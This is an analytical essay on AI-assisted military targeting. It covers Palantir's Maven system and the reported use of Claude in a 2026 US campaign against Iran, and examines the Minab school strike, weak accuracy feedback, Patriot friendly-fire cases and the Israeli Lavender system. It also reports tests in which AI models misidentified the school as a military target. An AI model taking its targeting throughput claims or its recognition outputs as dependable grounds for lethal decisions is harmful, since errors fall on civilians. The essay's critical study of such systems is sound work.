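The company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on a single map. Computer vision finds possible targets in the images and draws a yellow box around each. A user can then choose a target, compare the weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Palantir later added the language model Claude. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns in thousands of detections.

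US forces used Claude in the opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk. Accounts differ on what it did. Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively but did not draw up target lists, though that source had a reason to play down Claude's role. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. However, Maven includes much more than Claude.

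The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry found that the pace was only somewhat more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before Maven existed, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's claim. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Tech Policy Press that the 1,000 targets were not necessarily the result of AI. A force with enough aircraft and missiles, and a target list prepared in advance, might have hit them without it.

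Steckler reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, said computer vision had raised the number of targets the US military can process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. The 5,000 is better read as a claim about capacity, and it came without a figure for accuracy. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, repeated these figures as targets hit, but the campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day.

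CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up decisions without reducing their quality, because people can check the labels that AI puts on images. That depends on how much time they have. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. According to MeriTalk, the NGA's director said Army leaders want a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Someone could reject an obvious mistake in that time, but probably not find out what a building is now used for.

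### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

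The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. It appears to have been fully separated from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and the site was entered into Maven with the same error.

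Two other conditions made the error harder to catch. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and Maven reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had also cut the units for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site, a step that had become routine but was not mandatory. A review might not have caught the error.

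Early reports blamed people rather than AI for the strike on the Minab school in Iran. In March the Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account, from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis from the Asser Institute, notes that New York Times reporting did not tie the strike to Claude. In September Bloomberg's sources added that some staff had relied too much on Maven. These accounts are compatible, because relying too much on software is also a human error.

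| Possible role for AI | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| A model mistook the school for a military building | No published evidence; the error was in the database before the site went into Maven |
| Maven helped put the site on the first day's list | Officials say it emerged as a recommended target after going into Maven, but not whether people or software ranked it |
| Staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials say some did; Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault |
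| Claude contributed to the strike | Not established |

No official body has published a finding that AI contributed to the strike. Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude", but he did not say whether the military had used Claude for the strike.

The Pentagon could settle at least part of the question by publishing its report. In March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The next month, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that they intended to hold it until after the midterm elections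 of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

Members of Congress are trying to force the report's release. A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the armed services committee, which gives officials a reason to keep calling it incomplete. A Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the report, so he couldn't avoid the limit by keeping it unfinished.

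In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks on the school and on a site in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". That conclusion does not depend on whether AI was involved, because a commander must verify a target whatever tool proposed it.

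In November, the evaluation company Vals reported that publicly available AI models often identified the Minab school as a military target from satellite images, some taken as recently as 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not the model's part in any real operation. That reply is fair, and Opus 5.5 came out months after the February strike, so the test cannot show what any software did then. But the results suggest that armed forces should not rely on a general-purpose model to detect errors in target records.

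### Why feedback is weak

The missiles at Minab hit the building on the target list. Anyone who checked only whether they reached their aim point would have counted the strike as a success. Finding the mistake required checking whether the building belonged on the list.

That question is often hard to answer because investigators may be unable to visit the site, and a dead man's neighbours may disagree with the army that killed him about who he was. The Minab strike attracted attention because it killed many children in a building that was plainly a school. If a strike kills one man in an ordinary house, the records may list him as a militant permanently. Sullivan points out that even honest analysts tend to see what they expect to see.

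Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking these systems, so oversight depends largely on official inspectors. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA planned a joint evaluation of how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). But such an evaluation may not measure how often the targets were correct.

Speed is much easier to measure than accuracy. A headquarters knows by the evening how many targets it processed, but may need months to find out how many were wrong. Almost all the figures officials have volunteered about these systems therefore concern speed or volume, while the latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. A programme manager can show an increase in targets at the next budget meeting, but may be unable to show a fall in mistakes because nobody counted them before.

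### When the dead are on the same side

Armed forces learn more from an automated system's errors when those errors kill their own people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance and published a summary of its findings in January 2005.

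The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. Training exercises had exposed this problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot units also knew too little about what other forces could see in the air around them. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

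Patriot's designers planned for a war in which a crew might have only seconds to stop a large missile attack, and automatic operation made sense for that war. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Over that many flights, a system that wrongly attacked one in 20,000 would be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

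The same arithmetic applies to Lavender, because most people in Gaza are civilians. If software examined two million civilians and wrongly marked one in 500, it would put 4,000 of them on the list. A system can therefore classify nearly everyone correctly even though many of the people it marks are civilians.

The two Patriot incidents show that testing does little good if nobody repairs the faults it finds, and that automation designed for one kind of war can be dangerous in another. They are poor evidence of premature fielding, because Patriot does not use machine learning and had been in service since the 1980s.

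The military restricted Patriot before the invasion was over, much faster than it responded to Minab. The dead airmen belonged to the US Navy and a close ally, both of which could demand an explanation from the Army, while the families in Minab have no such influence over the Pentagon.

### The case that AI reduces mistakes

The research on civilian harm that Sullivan cites shows that people identified targets badly long before Project Maven. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could use the time saved to check each target more carefully.

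Minab gives this argument some support. Information that could have saved the school existed, but it was in the wrong system. Software that connected the analyst's remarks to the target record, or compared the record with a recent image, might have prompted someone to look again. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies.

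A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Suppose analysts approve 100 targets a day and two are wrong. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, ten will be wrong each day. For AI to reduce the harm, commanders would have to spend at least some of the time it saves on checking targets, but they are under pressure to use it for more strikes.

A good trial would use past cases in which investigators had established the truth, including some that involved schools on former military land or records several years out of date. Some analysts would work alone and others with Maven, under the time pressure of a real campaign. Independent testers would record how many civilian sites each group approved and how many real targets it missed. To show reliably that AI had cut a 2 per cent error rate to 1 per cent, they would need about 2,300 cases in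 each group, roughly the number of strikes in a week of the Iran campaign at its average pace.

The military could also investigate a random sample of its real strikes, rather than only those that journalists or relatives complain about. Without such a sample, nobody can tell whether known mistakes have fallen because targeting has improved or because fewer mistakes are being discovered.

### Whether the systems came too early

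The public record does not show whether Israel fielded Gospel too early, since it contains neither an error rate nor any account of tests. For Lavender, the officers' testimony is detailed enough to support a conditional judgement. If they are right, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and still stopped checking properly, although it would have lost little by waiting a few weeks to strike junior militants. On that account, using Lavender in this way was premature once harm to civilians is taken into account. This judgement would not hold if analysts examined every target independently, as the Israeli military says they did.

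The Pentagon had been developing AI for this work since 2017, so Maven was not rushed in the ordinary sense. Outsiders cannot tell whether more testing would have made it much more accurate. But by 2026 commanders were using it on a far larger scale, with a language model built in and fewer people to look for civilian harm.

Before the attack, the Pentagon could have tested how staff would use Maven under these conditions by hiding 50 outdated records among several hundred good ones and counting how many reached the final list. This would have taken days, and the delay would probably have done little harm because the United States chose when to begin the campaign. If some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, either nobody ran such an exercise or its lessons did not reach them. That would be good evidence that the military relied on Maven too early for a campaign of this size,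 but the claim that staff expected this depends on what unnamed officials have said about a report that the Pentagon has not released.
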